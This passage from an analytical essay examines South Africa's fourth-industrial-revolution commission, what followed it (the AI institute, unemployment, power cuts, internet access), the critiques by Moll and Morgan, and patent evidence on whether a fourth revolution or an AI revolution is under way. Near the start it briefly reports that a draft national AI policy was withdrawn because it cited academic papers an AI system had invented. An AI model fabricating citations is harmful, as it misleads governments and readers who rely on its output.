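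Steyn's verdict was soon partly out of date. In November 2022 the government launched an AI institute, with its first hubs at Marwala's university and at Tshwane University of Technology, and in May 2024 it adopted a national policy on data and cloud computing. The regulator had also auctioned radio spectrum for mobile broadband in March 2022, raising about 14 billion rand, but South Africa had been trying to sell that spectrum for years before the commission existed.

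In 2025 the deputy communications minister, Gungubele, promised in *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2025/26* to finish a national AI policy within the financial year. The government withdrew the draft policy in April 2026 because it cited academic papers that an AI system had invented. Pillai (2026) noted in *SA's AI future is being written on the factory floor* that the draft was meant to make the country a leader in the ethical governance of AI.

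Khusela Sangoni Diko, who was Ramaphosa's spokesperson when he appointed the commission, now chairs Parliament's communications committee. SAnews' *Moves to modernise communications legislation* (2025) quotes her complaint that most communications laws date from "an analogue era". In a statement from the Parliament of South Africa, she also criticised state bodies for building overlapping broadband networks with scarce money. She blamed the overlap on "a lack of joint planning", which the coordination council was supposed to prevent.

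Part of the trouble was that the state had to work through weak institutions. A 2024 committee report, published by the Parliamentary Monitoring Group, stated that the performance of the public broadcaster, the post office and the state's IT agency had regressed. The move to digital television, which the government had first planned for 2011, also remained unfinished. SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020) gave the deadline as December 2021. In March 2025 a court halted the analogue switch-off a few days before the latest date.

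The World Economic Forum's affiliated centre in South Africa lasted only four years, from December 2019 to December 2023, according to the Forum's *C4IR South Africa*. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, became its host only in 2021, according to CSIR's *Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution South Africa*. The centre worked with companies and government on rules for data, connected devices, blockchain and AI. Its successor, the South African Centre for Industry and Technology, opened at the University of Pretoria in 2025, according to the South African Government's *Deputy Minister Nomalungelo Gina on launch of South African Centre for Industry* (2025). The new name leaves out "fourth industrial revolution".

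The phrase has faded at the communications ministry as well. In *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*, the current minister, Malatsi, put "faster, reliable, and cheaper internet for all" first, especially for poor people in rural areas. Education officials still use the phrase. In July 2026, a technical college in the Western Cape was about to open a 4IR centre with money from state training bodies, Intel and HP, according to SAnews' *Deputy Minister to launch 4IR centre of excellence* (2026).

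### Jobs, electricity and internet access

The commissioners meant their strategy to serve the National Development Plan, which aims to cut unemployment to 6 per cent by 2030. The figures below come from Statistics South Africa, except those for power cuts, which come from the CSIR.

| | 2019 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, last quarter | 29% | about 31% (2025) |
| Hours of planned power cuts | 530 | 6,838 (2023) |
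| Households where someone can get online somewhere | 63% | 79% (2023) |
| Households with a fixed internet connection at home | 9% | about 15% (2023) |

In February 2026 the committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni Diko, welcomed the lowest unemployment in five years (*SONA Debate by Khusela Sangoni Diko MP*, 2026). That was accurate, but the rate was still higher than when Ramaphosa appointed the commission. 5G coverage had grown, but employment in the telecoms industry had fallen by 12.3 per cent, according to a briefing she gave journalists, which the Parliament of South Africa published in September 2025.

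Power cuts were in effect for more than three-quarters of the hours in 2023. Mobile operators spent heavily on batteries and generators to keep their masts running, so the commission's "single-biggest threat" directly held back the digital economy the commission wanted. The cuts became rare after March 2024. Eskom, the state power company, had repaired coal stations with the help of a 254 billion rand government debt rescue, and households and businesses had bought their own solar panels.

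Internet access improved most, with the share of South African households connected rising by about 15 percentage points in four years. The share of the world's people online rose by about 13 points over the same period. Household and individual figures aren't directly comparable, but these don't suggest that South Africa moved unusually fast.

### Moll's argument that the label is an ideology

Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, thinks the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" was never likely to help the unemployed. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology* (2022), he starts from the idea that an ideology works best when people take it for common sense. He borrows the term *hegemony* from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it for dominance that rests mainly on the consent of the dominated.

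Moll then tries to show how the phrase became common sense. He describes a formula in which speakers list between seven and fifteen impressive technologies, declare that they are converging as never before, predict that they will transform everything, and invoke the earlier industrial revolutions, each with its own emblem such as the steam engine. Anyone can use this formula without showing that the convergence is new. Moll argues that the convergence isn't new and that the world is still in the third revolution.

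He reasons that if the belief doesn't rest on evidence, something else must explain its success, so he asks who benefits from it. Since the 1980s many governments have followed what he calls neoliberal policies, which shift control of the economy from the state to private markets. The financial crisis of 2008 and growing inequality discredited those policies. He argues that the promise of a new era, made at Davos to the people who had gained most under them, draws attention away from the damage and persuades governments to invest in new technology.

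Moll's best evidence concerns jobs. In 2018 the World Economic Forum forecast that automation would destroy 75 million jobs and create 133 million, a net gain of 58 million. Moll traced these numbers to a survey that asked senior managers about their own companies. The International Labour Organization counted about 2 billion informal workers among the world's 3.3 billion workers. A survey of corporate managers cannot represent street traders or domestic workers, so it is a particularly poor guide for a country like South Africa. The labour statistics do not refute the forecast, though, because they describe how people worked at the time, not how many jobs automation would add.

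Moll's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that the idea is unsupported to the claim that it serves elites. An idea can benefit a group without owing its success to that group, and officials might have adopted the phrase because it was fashionable or because they hoped it was true. The commission's membership gives Moll some support, since companies that sell data and network equipment had seats on it and it recommended more of both. Its proposals fit his account less well, because a state that owned undersea cables, subsidised industry and ran an AI institute would not be leaving matters to the market.

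Moll also quotes Marwala's warning, reported in 2018, that those who failed to master the revolution would be "thrown into the dustbin of backwardness". Moll reads this as contempt for the poor. Marwala could equally have meant it for a government he thought complacent. Either way, he treated the revolution as something that would happen whatever South Africans decided.

### Morgan's critique of forecasts

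*Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?*, by the economist Jamie Morgan (2019), explains how this sense of inevitability arises without anybody arguing for it. He calls the result "quasi-determinism". Consultancies and the Forum announce a grand theme, and economists estimate how many jobs it will affect. Governments then cite the estimates because they need numbers for their reports. The estimates differ, but together they make one kind of future look settled, leaving only the question of how people should adapt to it.

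Morgan's example is a 2017 British government review, led mainly by senior executives. In its best case, the review forecast a net gain of 175,000 jobs, with 295,000 lost and 470,000 created. The reviewers thought their figures reasonable partly because consultants had found similar ones elsewhere and industry experts agreed with them. Morgan replies that the experts had read the same consultants' reports. He uses the phrase "you do it, we know you can" to sum up the review's remedies, which were training, advice centres and modest funding.

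That leaves out the political choice about what to do if machines can do more of the work. A society could shorten the working week, pay everyone a basic income, change who owns the machines, or leave displaced workers to retrain as best they can. Morgan describes the alternatives as a capitalism that frees many people from work and one that denies it to them.

South Africa's commissioners saw this choice more clearly than the British reviewers did. They wrote that the link between work and income would weaken and that the country would have to decide whether people ought to work at all, but their recommendations focused on skills and infrastructure. South Africa's closest equivalent to a basic income is a monthly grant for unemployed adults, which the government introduced in 2020 in response to the pandemic and initially set at 350 rand.

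Morgan's critique also has a limit, because some technologies arrive whatever one government decides. South Africa, with about 60 million people, could not have stopped the spread of language models, but it could still decide how to pay for schools, grants and power stations, and how to tax the companies that gained.

### Denmark

Denmark had low unemployment, dependable electricity and nearly universal internet access when its government also took up the phrase "fourth industrial revolution". In 2017 the prime minister set up a Disruption Council of ministers, executives, union leaders and others to prepare the country. Kasper Schiølin, a Danish researcher, studied this campaign in *Revolutionary dreams* (2020) and called the thinking behind it "future essentialism". People who think this way present the future as fixed, but desirable if a nation acts in time and dangerous if it does not.

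South African leaders offered the same bargain to a country in nearly the opposite condition. In Brookings' *A national strategy for harnessing the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Ramaphosa called the change "the great tectonic shift of our time", which suggests that people can do little but brace for it. If Danish and South African leaders make the same argument for urgency, it can't have come from a diagnosis of either country's problems.

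### The defenders' answer

In his 2016 book, Schwab regretted the lack of a "positive and common narrative" about the fourth industrial revolution, which he thought was needed to empower people and avoid a popular backlash. He also insisted that societies could shape the outcome. Any government that wants a difficult reform tries to persuade the public, and Schwab did so openly, though critics will object to the word "backlash".

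A shared phrase can also bring together people who would otherwise not meet. In April 2019 the telephone company Telkom, two universities and the City of Johannesburg were about to launch a partnership to encourage a national discussion, according to SAnews' *Big plans in store for 4IR, digital economy* (2019). In August 2020, after the first months of the pandemic, Ramaphosa wanted to use "4IR as a pivot for economic recovery", according to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa receives report on 4IR* (2020).

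South African supporters of the fourth industrial revolution often raised inequality before their critics did. At a black business summit in February 2019, the public enterprises minister, Pravin Gordhan, asked whether the revolution would serve "mass enhancement, instead of elite", according to SAnews' *Using 4IR to build an inclusive economy* (2019). In *4IR Presidential Commission Induction*, the communications minister, Ndabeni-Abrahams, told the new commissioners that "no one must be left behind" and called youth unemployment one of the country's most urgent challenges.

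Others wanted the country to produce technology as well as buy it. IOL's *Fourth industrial revolution presidential commission hands over landmark report to Ramaphosa* reports that Marwala urged South Africans to build the new technologies and not only use them. Ndabeni-Abrahams complained that "we are consumers" and that the country made no tablets or television sets. She was wrong about televisions, which the Chinese company Hisense assembles near Cape Town, but her point about dependence was reasonable.

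### Telling a useful slogan from a distracting one

These statements show good intentions, but not whether the slogan helped. A slogan is useful if it attracts money, people or decisions that would not have come without it. The AI institute is the best South African candidate, since the government set it up after the commission proposed it. The spectrum auction doesn't qualify because it was planned before the slogan was adopted. The new college centre falls in between. The state training bodies that helped pay for it are funded by a payroll levy that they must spend on training anyway, so the slogan can be credited only with whatever Intel and HP would not otherwise have given.

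Evidence that the 4IR slogan distracted from more urgent needs would be budgets or officials that moved from power stations, schools or rural networks to 4IR projects. The timing of the power cuts isn't evidence of this, because they began in 2007 and had causes such as poor maintenance and delays in building new plants. Nothing the commission started cost nearly as much as the Eskom rescue. On the evidence so far, the slogan diverted little money or attention, and it added little.

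Comparing South Africa with similar countries that never adopted the phrase would be a stronger test, particularly on internet access, where progress can happen quickly. The commission could have made such testing easier, since its terms of reference asked how to measure the effects of its proposals. A yearly public report on what each proposal had cost, who had paid and what had changed would let South Africans judge the results of adopting the phrase.

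## Whether it is one revolution

South Africa's commissioners adopted Schwab's phrase and numbering, though most of their recommendations would have made equal sense in a third industrial revolution. The number matters more for understanding what kind of change is under way. The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" combines three claims. The first is that recent change is comparable in size to the change steam or electricity brought. The second is that it differs in kind from the computer revolution. The third is that robots, gene editing, connected machines and the rest belong to a single event.

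Each claim can be true without the others. Smartphones could have changed daily life enormously while still being part of the computer revolution, and gene editing could be wholly new without having much to do with 3D printing. The figures on productivity and jobs are mainly evidence about size. The best evidence about distinctness and unity comes from the history of the technologies, patents, and studies of how fast inventions spread.

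### Moll's five criteria

Ian Moll, who argues that the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" works as an ideology, also makes a historical case against the word "fourth". Moll (2022), in *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, takes Britain between 1760 and 1850 as the model because historians treat it as the original industrial revolution. He finds five changes there, only one of which is new machines. Work changed, as people who had spun and woven at home now tended machines at an engine's pace. Relations at work changed, as factory owners and wage earners became classes with opposed interests. Communities changed when people left the land for overcrowded towns. The world economy changed too, because the mills depended on slave plantations in the American South for more than 80 per cent of their cotton.

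Moll concludes that a burst of invention is not enough to make an industrial revolution. He quotes the historian Lilian Knowles, who wrote a century ago that people call the Industrial Revolution a revolution because "when accomplished the change was fundamental", not because it was quick. By his criteria, a second revolution ran from 1865 to 1914 and a third began in 1969, but nothing since qualifies as a fourth.

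This is a demanding standard, but Schwab invited it by claiming that the new revolution was changing how people live, work and relate to one another. The years he was describing meet it poorly. American occupations changed unusually slowly between 1990 and 2017. The falling labour share and the growth of app-based driving changed relations at work, but much less than the creation of a factory working class did. The period's largest migration, of several hundred million Chinese villagers to the cities, does resemble Britain's, but most of the migrants went to building sites and production lines whose methods date from the second revolution.

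Moll's standard can give a firm answer only long afterwards. Schwab published his book sixteen years after the date he gives for the start of the fourth revolution. An observer sixteen years into the first, in 1776, would have found one or two water-powered cotton mills, a few of James Watt's new engines and a country that was still mostly rural. Applying Moll's criteria, that observer would have concluded that nothing fundamental was happening. The criteria support the conclusion that Schwab announced his revolution without enough evidence, which is weaker than Moll's conclusion that there is no fourth revolution.

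### Old inventions and new effects

Moll also asks the narrower question of whether there has been a revolution in technology. He went through more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles for *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'* (2023), noting every technology they assigned to the fourth industrial revolution. The most common were AI, machine learning, robotics, the internet of things, big data, blockchain and cyber-physical systems. Academics and the general public gave much the same list.

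He then traced each one back to its origins. Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play draughts in the 1950s, and Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. The first industrial robot started work in 1961. In the early 1980s, staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up a vending machine so they could check from their desks whether it had cold drinks. The inventors of 3D printing were already hardening liquid plastic with ultraviolet lasers in the 1980s. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described a secure chain of time-stamped records, the idea behind blockchain, in 1991. Moll concludes that none of the technologies he examined is a groundbreaking recent invention, and that all of them grew gradually out of the third revolution.

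The dates are mostly sound, but they do not show that the economic effects are old. Inventions often matter most long after somebody first makes them work:

| Technology | Early example | Later milestone | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Newcomen's pump, 1712 | First all-steam railway between two cities, 1830 | 118 |
| Electric motor | Faraday's demonstration, 1821 | Factories laid out around small motors, 1920s | about 100 |
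| Neural networks | Perceptron, 1957 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 65 |
| Industrial robots | First factory robot, 1961 | 5 million in use, 2025 | 64 |

Other milestones would give other gaps, but by any of them steam and electricity were no longer new when they transformed industry. If a technology belonged to the period of its invention, the electric motor would be part of the first industrial revolution, and the second would lose its most important machine. Moll's own chronology has the same problem. He says there was no industrial revolution between 1915 and 1965, yet the perceptron and the first factory robot both date from those years. He assigns them to the third revolution because of what they later led to, and Schwab could defend the fourth in the same way.

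Moll's history refutes Schwab's claim that many of the technologies were "in their infancy" in 2016. It also rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that an old technology has begun to have new effects, and Schwab mostly could not point to such effects.

Some of the effects have arrived since Moll wrote. His article cites the view that driverless vehicles were not ready for public roads and would need changes to their surroundings, an obstacle he called "seemingly intractable". Waymo now carries paying passengers on unmodified streets in 15 cities, though still only in areas it has mapped.

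### Speed

Schwab's claim that change is now faster than ever is easier to test. New technologies do reach countries sooner than they used to, but the delay was shrinking long before the internet. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used records of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention on average, and found that this delay shortened throughout the period.

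If velocity made the fourth revolution distinct, the data would have to show change speeding up around 2000 by more than the older trend would predict. Under steady acceleration, every generation could call its technology the fastest yet, including people in the 1850s and the 1920s.

Invention has sped up more clearly than adoption has. According to the European Patent Office (EPO) page *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, patent applications for these technologies have been growing by about 20 per cent a year, five times the rate for technology as a whole. At that pace they double in less than four years, compared with nearly eighteen for technology as a whole. This growth shows where companies expect to make money, and some of those companies will be wrong. The EPO's figures are also not independent support for Schwab's scheme, because its *Patents and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020)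 takes the term from his book.

The patent record does not fit the start date in Schwab's book well. *The enabling technologies of industry 4.0* (Martinelli, Mina and Moggi, 2021) counted American patents in six fields: robotics, AI, 3D printing, the internet of things, big data and cloud computing. The total grew by 14 per cent a year in the early 1990s but by only 3 per cent a year from 2001 to 2005, just after Schwab's start date. AI patents fell slightly in those years. Growth did not reach 24 per cent a year until the period from 2011 to 2014. On this measure, Schwab's 2015 article, which put the world "on the brink" of the revolution, dated it better than his book did.

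### Fusion

Schwab's main argument for treating the technologies as one revolution was that they were fusing across the physical, digital and biological worlds. The American writer Jeremy Rifkin objected in an article published just before the 2016 Davos meeting. He argued that computers turn words, pictures, movements and genes into the same kind of information, which networks then recombine. In his view, mixing domains is therefore inherent to digital technology, which had been doing it for decades. Moll agrees and adds that inventions combine in every period, as robotics and machine learning did in the 1980s.

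Rifkin's explanation works well for connected factories and apps such as Uber, but it is less complete for biology. CRISPR, the tool behind most gene editing, came from research on how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. Computers helped with that research but did not make it possible. Biology is Schwab's best candidate for a development the computer revolution does not explain, and Moll's list of popular technologies leaves out gene editing. But the more independent biology is of computing, the harder it is to describe all these changes as one revolution.

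Patent citations can show how far the other technologies have combined, because each patent cites the earlier ones it builds on. If the six fields were combining, their patents should increasingly cite one another. Martinelli and colleagues examined citations among patents in the six fields. For AI, robotics and 3D printing, well over 70 per cent went to patents in the same field. Patents in big data, cloud computing and the internet of things cited the other fields more often. By the end of the period, the industries using 3D printing and robotics were diverging from those using the other four technologies, and medical devices had become the largest user of both.

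Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli (2021), in *Robots, AI, and Related Technologies*, found more convergence in a larger and later sample, all 5.9 million applications that the US patent office published from 2002 to 2019. They identified robotics and AI applications by classification codes and then by words in the text, which catches inventions that use a technology without being classed under it. About a tenth of the applications with robotics codes also had AI codes, and more than a fifth of those that the word search linked to robotics also contained AI terms. They concluded that the two fields were converging on a single body of knowledge, especially at the edges, but this knowledge remained closely tied to earlier computer technologies.

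Together, the studies suggest that the digital technologies have partly fused, while 3D printing has developed largely separately. They do not test the link with biology. Even identifying the patents is difficult, and *Identification of Fourth Industrial Revolution technologies using PATSTAT data* (Menéndez, Nomaler and Verspagen, 2023) is devoted to that problem.

### Do the new patents break with the old ones?

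Martinelli, Mina and Moggi also tested whether the six fields look like general purpose technologies. They took 61,772 American patents filed between 1990 and 2014 and matched most of them with up to five others from the same technical class, granted in the same year to the same type of owner. They then compared the two groups on a measure called *generality*, which is high if later patents from many different classes cite a patent:

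generality = 1 − sum over classes of (class's share of the citing patents)²

A patent whose citations all come from one class scores 0. If they come equally from four classes, it scores 1 − 4 × (¼)², or 0.75. *Originality* applies the same formula to the patents that an invention itself cites, so it is high for inventions that draw on many fields.

| Field | Patents | More general than similar patents? | More original? |
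|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 28,525 | No | No |
| AI | 13,919 | No | Yes |
| 3D printing | 7,932 | No | No |
| Internet of things | 4,586 | No | No |
| Big data | 3,588 | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud computing | 3,222 | No | No |

As a group, the patents scored about a hundredth of a point lower than the comparison group on generality, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. Later inventors cited them for about five months longer, a sign of lasting influence. Martinelli and colleagues judged that only big data, and to a lesser extent AI, had the characteristics of a general purpose technology so far.

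This test measures how much a field stands out from its comparison group, not how large its effect is. AI patents are compared mainly with other computing patents, and computing is itself a general purpose technology. A field could therefore affect the whole economy and still look ordinary beside related fields.

Lee and Lee (2021) directly compared the technologies of the third and fourth revolutions, using patents, in *Is the fourth industrial revolution a continuation of the third industrial revolution*. The newer technologies at first appeared more original and more reliant on science. But patents of every kind had been moving in that direction, and once Lee and Lee adjusted for this trend, the differences vanished or reversed. The newer technologies also influenced a narrower range of fields. Their patents continued to cite older patents, while those of the third revolution had cited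 more recent work, a sign that they broke faster with earlier technology. Lee and Lee therefore describe the fourth revolution's technologies as evolutionary.

Lee and Lee add that these technologies were still more general and original than the average technology of the 2010s. This fits the findings of Martinelli and her colleagues better than it seems to, because Lee and Lee compared them with technology of all kinds, whereas Martinelli's team compared them with the most closely related technologies.

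Both studies probably understate AI. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, three years after the last patents in the sample of 61,772. Companies also keep much of what they know about training such models secret, so it does not appear in patents. The findings are a good description of the technologies Schwab was writing about, but someone would have to repeat the work to know whether they still hold for AI.

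### Counting revolutions

Authors who agree on most of the facts arrive at different totals because they use different rules for what makes a new revolution.

| Author | Count | Starting dates | What makes a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Gordon | Three industrial revolutions | 1750, 1870, 1960 | A cluster of inventions that raises productivity and living standards |
| Carlota Perez | Five technological revolutions | 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908, 1971 | A cluster of technologies with a cheap key input, new infrastructure and a new way of organising business |
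| Jeremy Rifkin | Three industrial revolutions | 19th century, 20th century, now under way | New communications combined with a new source of energy |
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee | Two machine ages | Steam engine, computer | The human power that machines multiply, first muscle and then mind |
| Klaus Schwab | Four industrial revolutions | about 1760, late 19th century, 1960s, about 2000 | Speed, breadth and effects on whole systems |
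| Ian Moll | Three industrial revolutions | 1760, 1865, 1969 | Fundamental change in work, class, community and the world economy as well as machines |

Perez dates each revolution from an event that showed investors what was possible. Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, Stephenson's *Rocket* won a locomotive trial in 1829, Andrew Carnegie started a large steelworks near Pittsburgh in 1875, Ford launched the Model T in 1908 and Intel released its first microprocessor in 1971. In her account, investors then rush in and inflate a bubble, which bursts, and the broad gains come only after governments and firms have adapted. A slow, unequal middle period is therefore normal, so the years after 2008 are not evidence against the computer revolution, whereas Gordon thinks they are.

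Perez's scheme belongs to a tradition that began with the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who thought capitalist economies moved in waves of about fifty years. The gaps between her dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, which average 50 but vary widely. Adding the shortest and longest gaps to 1971, her latest date, puts the next revolution between 2004 and 2034. That range is consistent with Schwab's revolution, one led by AI, or none yet. Moll cites the economist Angus Maddison's objection that nobody has explained why innovation should come in regular waves. He also reports, with some discomfort, that the historian Eric Hobsbawm thought the theory had produced good forecasts.

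Perez divides the past more finely than the other authors, separating steam from the first mills and cars from steel. Her 2024 essay *What Is AI's Place in History?* treats AI as a development within the fifth revolution, though someone using such fine divisions could reasonably separate AI from the microprocessor too.

Rifkin's rule is more unusual, because it requires a new form of communication and a new source of energy together. In *The Third Industrial Revolution* (2011) he paired steam-powered printing with coal, then the telephone and broadcasting with oil, and now the internet with renewable energy. By this rule, a new kind of software cannot start a revolution by itself, and the third revolution is unfinished, since fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Rifkin had been writing about digital technology for two decades before Schwab's book and had advised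 Angela Merkel, whose government was meanwhile promoting *Industrie 4.0*. He had a stake in the count staying at three, though his argument about digitisation does not depend on it.

Of the rules in the table, only Schwab's could be met by a faster version of the previous revolution. Gordon's requires a rise in productivity growth, Moll's requires a new social order, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee's requires machines to multiply a human power they had not multiplied before. Schwab relies on speed and breadth, which are matters of degree, so his count of revolutions depends on the threshold he chooses. He never says how much faster a change must be to count as a new revolution.

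Moll thinks the dispute is about whether society and politics are changing rapidly and fundamentally, not only about words. He thinks the claim that they are helps to hide the exploitation of poorer countries and people. Still, the right number of revolutions depends partly on the purpose of the count. A historian of working life has good reason to use Moll's rule, and an investor may prefer Perez's. None of the rival rules supports a break at 2000 that covers robots, genes and networks together.

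### AI as a separate revolution

The narrower claim that AI alone is the new general purpose technology has largely replaced Schwab's, and Schwab has moved towards it. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. At that speed, the first revolution would have taken about eight years by Schwab's dates. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

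This version avoids the problem of unity because it concerns one technology, but whether AI is distinct from the computer revolution is still disputed. Perez has good grounds for keeping it in the same revolution, since it runs on that revolution's chips and learned to write from text collected on the internet. But depending on an earlier technology doesn't rule out a separate revolution. Electricity depended on steam, and many power stations still burn fuel to drive steam turbines, yet nearly everybody counts electricity as a separate revolution because it made possible things that steam engines could not do. There is a similar case for machines that learn skills nobody can write down. Brynjolfsson and McAfee recognise the same difference but call it a second phase of the second machine age.

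*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known case against treating AI as exceptional. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products. They expect economic and social transformation to take decades because each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. They reject the view of AI as a superintelligent being that determines its own future.

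Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" gives electricity and the internet as examples of normal technology. Electricity was central to the second industrial revolution, even though it took about 40 years to show up in productivity. They could therefore be right that AI will change society slowly, and AI could still count as a separate industrial revolution. They disagree with Hassabis about how fast the change will happen and whether people will control it, but much less about how large it could eventually be.

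In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" but expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. They call the view that superintelligence will overcome these human and organisational limits *technological determinism*, and attribute it to many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's fiercest critics. They are also impatient with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping AI under control would need no drastic policy interventions. The emphasis has since shifted, and the new essay says that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

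Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as an example. Determinists expect AI to cure most diseases quickly. A sceptic replies that AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor's group accepts this reply and asks whether regulators could make trials quicker, for instance by allowing more testing by computer simulation. This question is more useful than either prediction because it concerns something people could change. The pace of an AI revolution therefore depends partly on policy, so past delays are an imperfect guide to future ones.

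The comparison with electricity would fail if AI took over research. Electric motors raised output in almost every industry, but they did not design better motors. A technology that improves its own successors could shorten the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on, at least in invention. Factories would still have to rearrange their machines, and hospitals would still have to run trials. Kapoor and colleagues have started a research programme on whether AI can do AI research. They report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended research by AI agents, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the trial regularly as the models improve.
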